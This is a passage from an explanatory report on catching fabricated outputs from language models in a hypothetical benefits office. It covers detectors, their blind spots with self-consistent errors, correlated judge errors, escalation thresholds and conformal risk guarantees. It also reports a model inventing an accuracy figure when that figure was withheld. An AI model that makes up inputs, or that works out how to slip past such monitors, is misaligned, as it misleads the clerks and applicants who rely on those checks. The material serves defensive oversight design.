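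The correction can also mislead when the office changes models. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased under some differences between the labelled files and the files being judged, such as a different share of fabrications, provided that the judge's two error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that those rates may differ from one model to another. Suppose the office installs a new model that also fabricates 1% of incomes but presents them in a format that raises the judge's false-alarm rate to 6%. The judge then flags 6.74% of files. Correcting this with the old rates gives an estimated fabrication rate of 2.3%, and the office might reject the new model because of the judge's errors.

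The size of such mistakes depends on the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by that gap. The office's judge has a gap of 75 points, so an error of one point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.3 points in the result. The figures from Cheng and colleagues imply a gap of only 32 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of grounding, so the same error becomes about 3.1 points.

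The office can avoid the correction by using the judge only to choose which files people label. Clerks could check 1,000 random files from those the judge flagged and 1,000 from the rest, then weight the two groups by size, as with the self-employed applicants. If the judge performs as assumed, about 14% of flagged files and 0.2% of the others contain a fabrication. The margin of error for the overall rate is then about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for a simple random sample of 2,000 files. If the judge is less accurate than assumed, the estimate will be less precise but still valid, because people label every sampled file.

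## Detecting a fabrication before the decision is made

By the time an audit counts the incomes the model made up last month, the refusal letters have gone out. To stop a particular letter, the benefits office needs a detector, which runs alongside the pipeline and scores how likely each output is to be fabricated. Because nobody knows the correct income yet, the detector has to use indirect evidence: whether the model gives the same answer again, whether the source document supports the answer, what happens inside the model as it writes, or whether a second model agrees.

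### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A detector can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. It needs only the text the model produces, so it works even if the office rents the model from another company.

The best-known measure is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it from an idea that three of them had published a year earlier. Their article, which appeared in *Nature*, describes three steps. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Another model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same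 answer. Finally, the detector calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means a sum over all the groups. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A second version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting works about as well.

Suppose the benefits office's model reads a blurred payslip ten times and returns 2,150 seven times, 2,750 twice and 2,760 once. The score is

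−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The score ranges from 0, when all ten figures are identical and form a single group with p = 1 (since ln 1 = 0), to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten are different.

A score of 0 therefore shows only that the model gave the same answer each time. Suppose the prompt includes a sample payslip for 2,150 dollars to illustrate the format, and the model copies that figure whenever a page is blank. All ten samples agree, so the fabrication gets the same score as a correct reading of a legible payslip. Neither more samples nor a different threshold would separate the two cases. The office also has to allow some randomness for this check, because a model set to always pick the most probable token would give ten identical answers.

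Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they aim to detect only "confabulations". They define these as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which is narrower than NIST's definition.

The researchers measured performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fabrication as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct output. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, while three alternatives averaged between 0.687 and 0.698. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few mistakes with them. The result therefore applies to recall from memory, whereas a benefits office mostly needs a model to read documents.

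Later tests of semantic entropy were less favourable. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 further answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on other errors but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that pattern continues, an office that upgrades to a larger model will have fewer errors, but semantic entropy will miss a larger share of them.

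*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Semantic entropy scored 0.51–0.61 on answers based on retrieved documents and 0.52–0.56 on summaries. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words were by its own estimates, scored higher on the document-based answers (0.62–0.74) and needs only one answer. The study used five samples instead of ten, and its main tests covered four fairly small models, so semantic entropy might do better elsewhere.

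### Checking each claim against a source

A source check needs the output and the document it should be based on. The detector splits the output into separate claims, finds the passages most relevant to each, and judges whether they support it. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, the checker cuts each document into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and gives a model only the two chunks most similar to the claim. The detector gives a verdict on every claim, which a clerk can check quickly if the passage comes with it.

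Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report how well checkers performed as of November 2026 on 29,320 human-labelled claims. The best systems, including their own company's, reached a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%, which is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. Two commercial models they tested individually each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones.

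A checker doesn't have to be large. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes one with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that scored 78.1% on the same collection, slightly above a checker seven times its size. On scientific claims, however, the small checker's score fell to 64.7% and the larger one's to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

When a model extracts an income from a payslip, an ordinary program can do much of the checking by searching the payslip for the number. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, a difficult set on which only 49% of the values were correct. The published figures imply that about 63% of the values with a location in the document were right, compared with 28% of the rest. Failure to find a number is therefore a strong warning. Finding the number is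 only weak reassurance, because 2,150, for example, could appear on the payslip as the applicant's total pay for the year so far.

The check can also miss errors made during extraction. If OCR turns 1,150 into 2,150 and the program searches the OCR text, it will confirm the wrong number. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) explains that the model's own confidence doesn't solve this problem, because a model can copy garbled text with high confidence when it has no information that the text was garbled. The paper proposes combining the model's output with the image quality, the position of the value on the page, the OCR text and a second extraction by a different method.

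### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model writes, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether the token belongs to a fabrication. The simplest kind calculates

probability of fabrication = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The office then gets a score for each word as the model produces it.

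Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. To build a training set of about 25,000 samples, they had models write long, detailed answers and had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not. The table gives the AUROC on text from Llama 3.3 70B. The adapted probe also makes small changes to the model, which improves detection but can alter what the model writes.

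| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Adapted probe | Fabrications the adapted probe catches at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |

Errors in the labels limit both the probes and the test. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. They consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use and did not train them to find text that contradicts a supplied document, which is the error that matters most in the benefits office.

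Probes are easiest to use with open models, because companies that rent out their models rarely expose the activations. However, Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could score another model's text with an AUROC usually only 0.02–0.04 lower. The office could therefore pass a closed model's output through an open model, though it would also have to run that model.

A detector would still need labelled errors for training. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for an idealised setting, that examples of correct text alone are generally not enough for reliable detection, but that adding labelled errors makes it possible. Real errors would be slow to collect, since only 1% of the office's incomes are fabricated.

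### A second model as judge

The office can also give a second model, the judge, the question, the output and preferably the document, and ask whether the output is correct. The judge returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. If it has the document, this is a form of source check. If it doesn't, it can rely only on its training and on how plausible the text looks. The GPT-4o judge in *The Hallucination Snowball* worked without the document and found fewer errors at each later stage of the chain.

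The main weakness of using one model to check another is that both can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, a GPT judge may approve errors that GPT models in general fail to recognise. The review also found that judges were unreliable at detecting hallucinations in clinical summaries and sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

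It is less clear how much a judge from another company helps. Tan and colleagues identified questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating the same error, and found that Llama 3.1 70B did likewise on only 9.6% of them. Adding a probe on a second model to one on the model that wrote the answer raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges that mark work against written criteria and found correlated errors across vendors and model types. Part of that correlation may come from disagreement among the human raters, whereas a trivia question usually has one right answer.

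*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that adding more judges also helps less than their number suggests. Models reading a smudged payslip will probably tend to make the same error, because its cause is in the image. If a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, three models may all read an 8.

### Why published scores can be too high

Researchers need to know which answers are wrong before they can score a detector. Many have labeled an answer wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. This method is crude because long answers tend to fail it even when they are correct. Detectors that respond to length then score well because they agree with the faulty labels.

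*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on short factual questions using both ROUGE and labels from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed much better with human ratings. In the worst case, switching from ROUGE to these labels lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy changed less on average, from 0.782 to 0.712 for one model and from 0.751 to 0.760 for the other.

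When the prompts included a few sample answers, the average length of an answer was almost as good a detector as semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.77 for one model and 0.71 against 0.73 for the other. Length would be useless in the benefits office, where a made-up income usually has as many digits as a real one.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a different flaw in four of the six collections they examined. These put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, so a detector could succeed by noticing differences in wording. A simple text comparison with no access to the model scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of these collections. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe scored 0.96 there, but 0.62 once the model had to write its own answers.

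Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 22 methods on two collections without this flaw. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, their probe and an older one, SAPLMA, both scored 0.91, though the text comparison still scored 0.77. On RAGTruth, where answers should be based on retrieved documents, SAPLMA scored only 0.46. Their results include one method that scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, although they say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

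Li and colleagues also tested SAPLMA on RAGTruth and got 0.70–0.78. The difference may come from the labels, since Li and colleagues generated new answers and had GPT-4o-mini label them, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used experts' labels. For an office that works with documents, this is the most important disagreement in the research on probes, and the office can't settle it without testing a probe on its own files.

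Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, named item or sentence. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is therefore a poor way to choose a detector.

### When fabrications are rare

A fair test and a high AUROC still don't guarantee a useful detector. The benefits office's check, with its 80% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate, has these results each month:

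| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated incomes | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct incomes | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,875 | 47,125 | 50,000 |

Only about 14% of the flags are right. The general formula, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applies to automatically built datasets, is

share of flags that are right = π × s / (π × s + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of outputs that are fabricated, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. The check is still informative, because a flagged file is 14 times as likely as a random one to contain a fabrication. Among the files it doesn't flag, the rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

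The AUROC doesn't reflect how common fabrications are. A detector flags every output whose score is above a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more fabrications but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. Sensitivity is the share of fabrications that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other outputs that are flagged, so the curve is the same whether fabrications make up 1% of outputs or half of them.

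If the scores of correct and fabricated incomes both follow bell curves of the same width, the office's check has an AUROC of about 0.96. That is higher than almost every result above, yet most of the incomes it flags are correct. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79, the average Farquhar and colleagues reported, would catch only about 31% of fabrications at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

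Tests on realistic data confirm that false alarms matter most. *HalluPeer* (2026) used 1,161 real reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. A model trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only about one flag in 14 was correct. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and wrongly flagged three or four of the other reviews (0.3%). Because there were only 20 hallucinations to catch, Opus's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

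The next table applies rates from several studies to the office's 50,000 files. The studies used other kinds of text, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how these detectors would perform on payslips.

| Source of the rates | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's assumed check | 80% | 5% | 400 | 2,475 | 14% |
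| Adapted probe, Obeso and colleagues | 72% | 10% | 360 | 4,950 | 7% |
| Single claim checker, Hobbs and Hinson | 67% | 11% | 335 | 5,445 | 6% |
| Trained model, *HalluPeer* | 100% | 22.1% | 500 | 10,940 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *HalluPeer* | 85% | 0.3% | 425 | about 150 | 74% |

The office can also get a larger share of correct flags by running a detector where fabrications are more common. If 10% of incomes from blurred photographs are made up, 64% of the same check's flags on those files would be correct. This assumes that the check has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate on blurred pages, which the office would have to test.

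### Matching the detector to the output

Extracted fields are the easiest to check because each contains one short value that should appear in a known place. A program can confirm that the source file isn't empty and then search it for the value. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studied a similar problem, detecting false references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false references but wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real ones. Giving it database searches raised both rates, to 96.7% and 47.8%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

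Kim and colleagues got much better results when a lookup program ran first and passed only unresolved references to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper bound. Running a program first should still suit the benefits office, since it can settle most legible payslips and leave the rest to a model.

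An office might also have the model rate its confidence in each field. The AUROC of this method was 0.845 in the study of receipts but 0.692 in *Beyond Logprobs*, so a published result for one set of documents does not reliably predict how well the method will work on another.

Each claim in a summary needs to be checked against the source. Li and colleagues tested detectors that rely on repeated answers, probabilities or activations, and none scored above 0.70 on summaries. Long documents are hard for source checkers too. On summaries of full-length news articles, Hobbs and Hinson's system had a balanced accuracy of 76%, while the six systems with the next-best overall averages scored 64–68%.

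Free text, such as a refusal letter or a chatbot's reply, mixes facts with advice and questions that no document needs to support. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of a legal chatbot, found that two ready-made source checkers caught 97–98% of hallucinations, but only 28–31% of their flags were correct. A multi-stage process that filtered out harmless remarks raised this share to about 54%. Probes are most promising for free text that has many names, dates and citations but no source document.

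The running costs differ widely. The table assumes one income per file.

| Detector | Extra work for each income | For 50,000 incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten more readings by the model | 500,000 readings |
| Text search | One search by an ordinary program | Almost nothing |
| Source check by a model | One short request per claim | About $48 at the rate in *DEER* |
| Probe | About a tenth of a second for SAPLMA, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Under two hours of computing, plus the labels for training |
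| Second model as judge | One more reading, with the document | 50,000 readings |

The *DEER* checker costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims and was right 77% of the time. That price is for text, so checking photographs could cost more. Checking a summary with 20 claims would cost 20 times as much as checking a single income figure.

For most of these methods, the computing costs less than reviewing the flagged files. The office's check flags 2,875 files a month, which would take clerks about 240 hours to review at five minutes a file. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about 100 of those hours, which could easily justify a more expensive detector.

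## Deciding which cases the system may settle alone

Clerks could check all 50,000 applications, only those a detector flags, or none. Escalation means sending a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. It is worthwhile when the errors it prevents cost more than the person's time.

### The escalation rule

Let p be the chance that the pipeline's decision on a case is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the cost of a review and m the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the decision stands without review, the expected loss is p × L. If a clerk reviews it, the office pays r, and the errors the clerk misses still cost p × m × L on average. Acting alone is cheaper if

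p × L < r + p × m × L

or, rearranged,

p < r / (L × (1 − m))

Suppose a review costs $10. That pays for 15 minutes at $40 an hour, enough to compare the figure with the documents and sometimes phone the applicant. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, also calculates the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay. Suppose too that a wrong decision costs $2,000, not the $400 assumed earlier, because a refused family may go months without the benefit. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, the limit is

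10 / (2,000 × 0.6) ≈ 0.83%

The model fabricates 1% of incomes. If every fabrication leads to a wrong decision, the average case is above the limit and a clerk should review it, because the review costs $10 and prevents $12 of expected loss. If a wrong decision cost $400, the limit would be 4.2% and the same review would cost more than it saved.

| Share of errors reviewers miss (m) | Limit on p | Should a clerk review the average case? |
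|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | Yes |
| 20% | 0.63% | Yes |
| 40% | 0.83% | Yes |
| 50% | 1.00% | Makes no difference |
| 60% | 1.25% | No |
| 80% | 2.50% | No |

The office should automate more cases when its reviewers miss more errors, but a high miss rate (m) is a poor reason to give up on review, because it depends partly on what reviewers can see and how much time they have. Reducing m from 60% to 40% would prevent another $4 of loss per case, so showing clerks the payslip is worthwhile if it achieves that reduction for less than $4 per case.

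In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive that, with perfect reviewers, the system should act only if its chance of being right is above 1 − r/L. This threshold is 99.5% here, which matches the first row of the table. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers an AI agent that can pass a task to a more senior agent that is right with probability q. The first agent should then escalate only if its own chance of being right is below q − r/L. This version suits a clerk who works out the income from scratch and can make mistakes that the model did not. If such a clerk is right 99% of the time, the office should escalate only cases with more than a 1.5% chance of error.

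### Whose loss counts

The rule adds the office's $10 to the applicant's $2,000 as though the same person paid both. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, one human does bear the cost of both the labour and the error. In the benefits office, the family that is wrongly refused bears most of L. If an error costs the office only $200, mainly for handling appeals, and the office counts only that cost, its limit rises to 8.3%, so it would leave cases unreviewed even when one in 12 was wrong. The SNAP payment error rate gives a state little reason to count the family's share, because the rate omits wrongful refusals.

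The office should therefore include the applicant's loss in L, although a dollar figure is a crude measure of an eviction. It should also treat refusals and approvals separately. The earlier, more realistic estimate of 120 wrongful refusals and 70 wrongful approvals a month amounts to 0.38% of all decisions, which is below the limit. But if the office refuses about 10,000 people a month, 1.2% of its refusals are wrong, compared with 0.18% of its approvals. Even with the same L for both, a clerk should review every refusal but doesn't need to review the approvals.

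Reviewing 10,000 refusals would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time clerks. An office with fewer clerks has to choose which refusals to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of error, whether a reviewer can fix it, its impact and the cost of review. A refusal based on an unreadable payslip has a high chance of error, but a second look won't help unless the clerk also phones the employer. The evidence for this ranking is modest. With enough reviewers for 20% of cases, the ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure, and its advantage on another depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers could fix.

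### Calibration

The rule requires a value of p for each case, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model how confident it is. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that 90% of the incomes reported with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

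Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, logic, reading and other questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. When they predicted someone's age at death to within a year, their confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the benefits office, this pattern makes the riskiest files look safer than they are. Reasoning models did much better on the lifespan questions, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others.

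ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the single human tester, who had internet access. Five models scored worse than the guesser. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, a model that knows many of the answers has to be badly overconfident to do that poorly. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several models that beat it.

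Good calibration is not enough to choose which cases to escalate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error but gives right and wrong answers the same score. If the benefits model were right about 99% of incomes and attached 99% confidence to every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the office couldn't use the scores to choose which files to check.

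Stated confidence is also coarse. With a limit of 0.83%, the system may act alone only above 99.17% confidence, but a model that reports either 95% or 100% cannot distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk. The office can instead measure how often outputs with a given score are wrong, whether the score comes from the model or from a detector. In *Beyond Logprobs*, which combines several such signals, fields in the top confidence band were 99.1% accurate, compared with about 73% overall. That band's error rate of 0.9% is still slightly above the limit. By the rule of three, the office would need about 360 error-free cases in a band to show that its error rate is below 0.83%.

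Another option is to let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. For two other models, the estimated accuracy for escalating half the time was above 100%, so they would usually have escalated even a prediction that was certain to be correct. Replacing one model with another from the same company could therefore greatly change how many cases a clerk has to review.

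When GPT-5-mini reasoned for longer and was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, it chose the option with the lower expected loss 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. The researchers also trained a small model to calculate the expected loss step by step, and it made almost no mistakes. But when they withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. An office can avoid this by having an ordinary program apply the rule.

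### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system decides some cases and abstains on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should reject a case given the penalties for errors and rejections. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A stricter threshold on the system's confidence score lowers coverage and, if the score tracks accuracy, usually lowers the risk too. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at the same coverage, since otherwise one may seem more accurate only because it answers fewer questions.

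The benefits office's check, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, is one point on this trade-off. The table is based on the assumptions that every fabrication causes a wrong decision, each wrong decision costs $2,000, and reviewers miss 40% of errors.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost of review | Wrong decisions left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 100% | 1% | $0 | 500 | $1,000,000 |
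| Review flagged cases | 94% | 0.21% | $28,750 | 260 | $548,750 |
| Review everything | 0% | None | $500,000 | 200 | $900,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases is by far the cheapest policy, but it leaves 60 more wrong decisions than reviewing every case. It saves $471,250 on reviews, or about $7,850 for each additional wrong decision. An office that estimates the loss from a wrong decision at more than that should review every case.

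Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, used selective prediction to compare 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence, and verdicts below a threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the coverage, a is the system's accuracy on the cases it settles and h is the clinician's accuracy on the rest. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

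GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%, because its confidence better distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Neither model's confidence distinguished them very well, with an AUROC of 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Sonnet 5, and no system scored above 0.71.

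The gap in review is approximate because both systems overshot the target, reaching 82.8% and 85.6%. Even so, Sonnet 5 achieved higher reliability with less review than GPT-5.4. The systems overshot because a threshold can only separate confidence values that a system outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro output just five different values and met the target only by sending every case to review.

No clinician took part, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but acknowledge that the escalated cases may be harder than average. They also calculated that, to meet the target, reviewers must be right 67.7% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 80.5% of the time with GPT-5.4. An office could compare such a figure with the measured accuracy of its own clerks.

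### Conformal risk control

A threshold that worked well on last month's labelled cases may simply have been lucky. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a way to allow for this. The office takes n cases with known answers and calculates the average loss R̂ that each possible threshold would have caused. It then uses the least strict threshold for which

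n/(n + 1) × R̂ + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target and B is the largest possible loss on one case.

Let the loss be 1 if the pipeline settles a case alone and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. With 2,000 labelled cases and a target of 0.5%, the formula allows nine such errors, because (9 + 1)/2,001 is just under 0.5%. With only 100 labelled cases, B/(n + 1) alone is 0.99%, so no threshold meets the target and every case goes to a person.

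The extra term gives the next case the largest possible loss. If the office knew that case's true loss, it could add the case to the sample and might choose a looser threshold that still met the target on average over all n + 1 cases. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would also be within the target. The formula's threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss under the formula is within the target too.

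This proof depends on two main assumptions. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. A sample of appeals would violate this assumption, as would cases from before a model update. The loss must also be monotonic, meaning that it never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The loss defined above is monotonic because a stricter threshold only moves cases from the pipeline to a person.

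A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among automated cases, which an office might prefer to control. Suppose the pipeline settles 1,000 cases and gets five wrong, a rate of 0.5%. A stricter threshold might leave 400 cases with four wrong, a rate of 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when a loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, the formula for setting the threshold can miss its target by almost any amount.

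Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a corrected guarantee for the error rate among automated cases. If the office picks the loosest threshold that meets the target on its sample, the guaranteed rate is the target plus at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the most places the threshold can move on the ranked list of cases when the office removes any one case. E[K] is the average of K over possible samples. If E[K] is 2 and the sample has about 2,000 cases, a target of 0.5% gives a guarantee of about 0.7%.

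### What the guarantee omits

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible samples of labelled cases as well as over new cases. An office has only one sample, and the threshold it sets from that sample may produce an error rate above the target. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, a similar rule accepted 31.8% of the fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from receipts. The error rate among these averaged 9.6%, within the target of 10%, but it exceeded the target in 47.5% of random splits of the data.

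Stronger guarantees limit the chance of a bad threshold. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) uses such a guarantee to approve some fields on invoices and order forms automatically and send the rest to people. But stronger guarantees can leave few fields for the system to approve alone. In the study of receipts, the strictest version accepted only 6.0% of fields, partly because errors on the same receipt tend to occur together, which reduces the effective sample size. An office with cleaner documents could automate more.

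The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that reviewers miss if the loss counts only decisions the pipeline makes alone. If the office counted those errors too, no threshold could meet a target below 0.4%, because 200 wrong decisions remain even when clerks review every case.

The guarantee also does not protect each person or group. Suppose self-employed people are 5% of applicants, and the pipeline settles 5% of their cases wrongly without review, compared with 0.26% for everyone else. The average across all applicants is 0.5%, so the office meets its target even though self-employed people face about 19 times the risk.

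Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set separate thresholds for groups of questions. On one multiple-choice test, these thresholds eliminated observed violations for two small open models but reduced the share of questions the models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. In the benefits office, the same approach would send many more cases to review and require enough labelled cases for each group.

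### When the mix of cases changes

If the self-employed share of applicants rises from 5% to 15%, the office's average rises from 0.5% to 0.97%, even though the pipeline treats each group as before. Salem and colleagues found that the ordinary method, which uses one threshold for everyone, exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted.

An office that knows the new mix can correct for it by counting each self-employed case in its labelled sample three times and every other case about 0.9 times. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that a weighted version of their formula keeps the guarantee if the relationship between the files and the right answers stays the same. A new model or a fault in the upload software would break that condition.

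Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested a more drastic change by choosing thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The models extracted names from text or answered questions, and the target was an error rate of 10%. They missed it in 14 of 16 tests. The new datasets were very hard, with average losses of 40–84% before any escalation. Kotte shows that if the error rate without escalation is μ, any method that meets the target must escalate at least

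(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. With μ at 40% and a target of 10%, that is a third of them, however good the confidence score is. In the benefits office, lowering the error rate among automated cases from 1% to 0.5% requires at least 251 escalations a month, but only a perfect detector could manage with so few.

Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold as results came in, but 14 of the 16 tests still failed at every adjustment speed. This method used results only from the cases it had automated, so it could detect a change only after automating cases affected by it. A monitor that received the right answer for every case, including the escalated ones, had no violations because it withheld automation whenever it could not confirm that the error rate was within the target.

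The benefits office has the opposite gap. Its clerks answer the cases they review, with some mistakes, but the office learns almost nothing about the automated ones unless someone appeals. To notice a change in time, it has to keep sending clerks a random sample of the cases the pipeline would otherwise settle alone.

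## Designing the pipeline and loosening oversight in stages

Detectors and escalation rules deal with fabrications after a model has produced them. The benefits office can use ordinary software to prevent many fabrications, some of them before the model has read anything.

### Before the model reads the file

The surest way to avoid a made-up income is to have a program copy the applicant's monthly pay into the file from tax agency or payroll records, where these exist, instead of asking a model for it. The VA could have done this for contract values. A copied income can still be out of date, omit cash work or belong to someone else with the same name.

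Copying a field is safer than retrieval, where a search supplies documents but the model still writes the answer. In the tests described earlier, retrieval roughly halved both Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate and the rate of invented Python packages. Neither result is good enough for a step that decides whether a family gets money.

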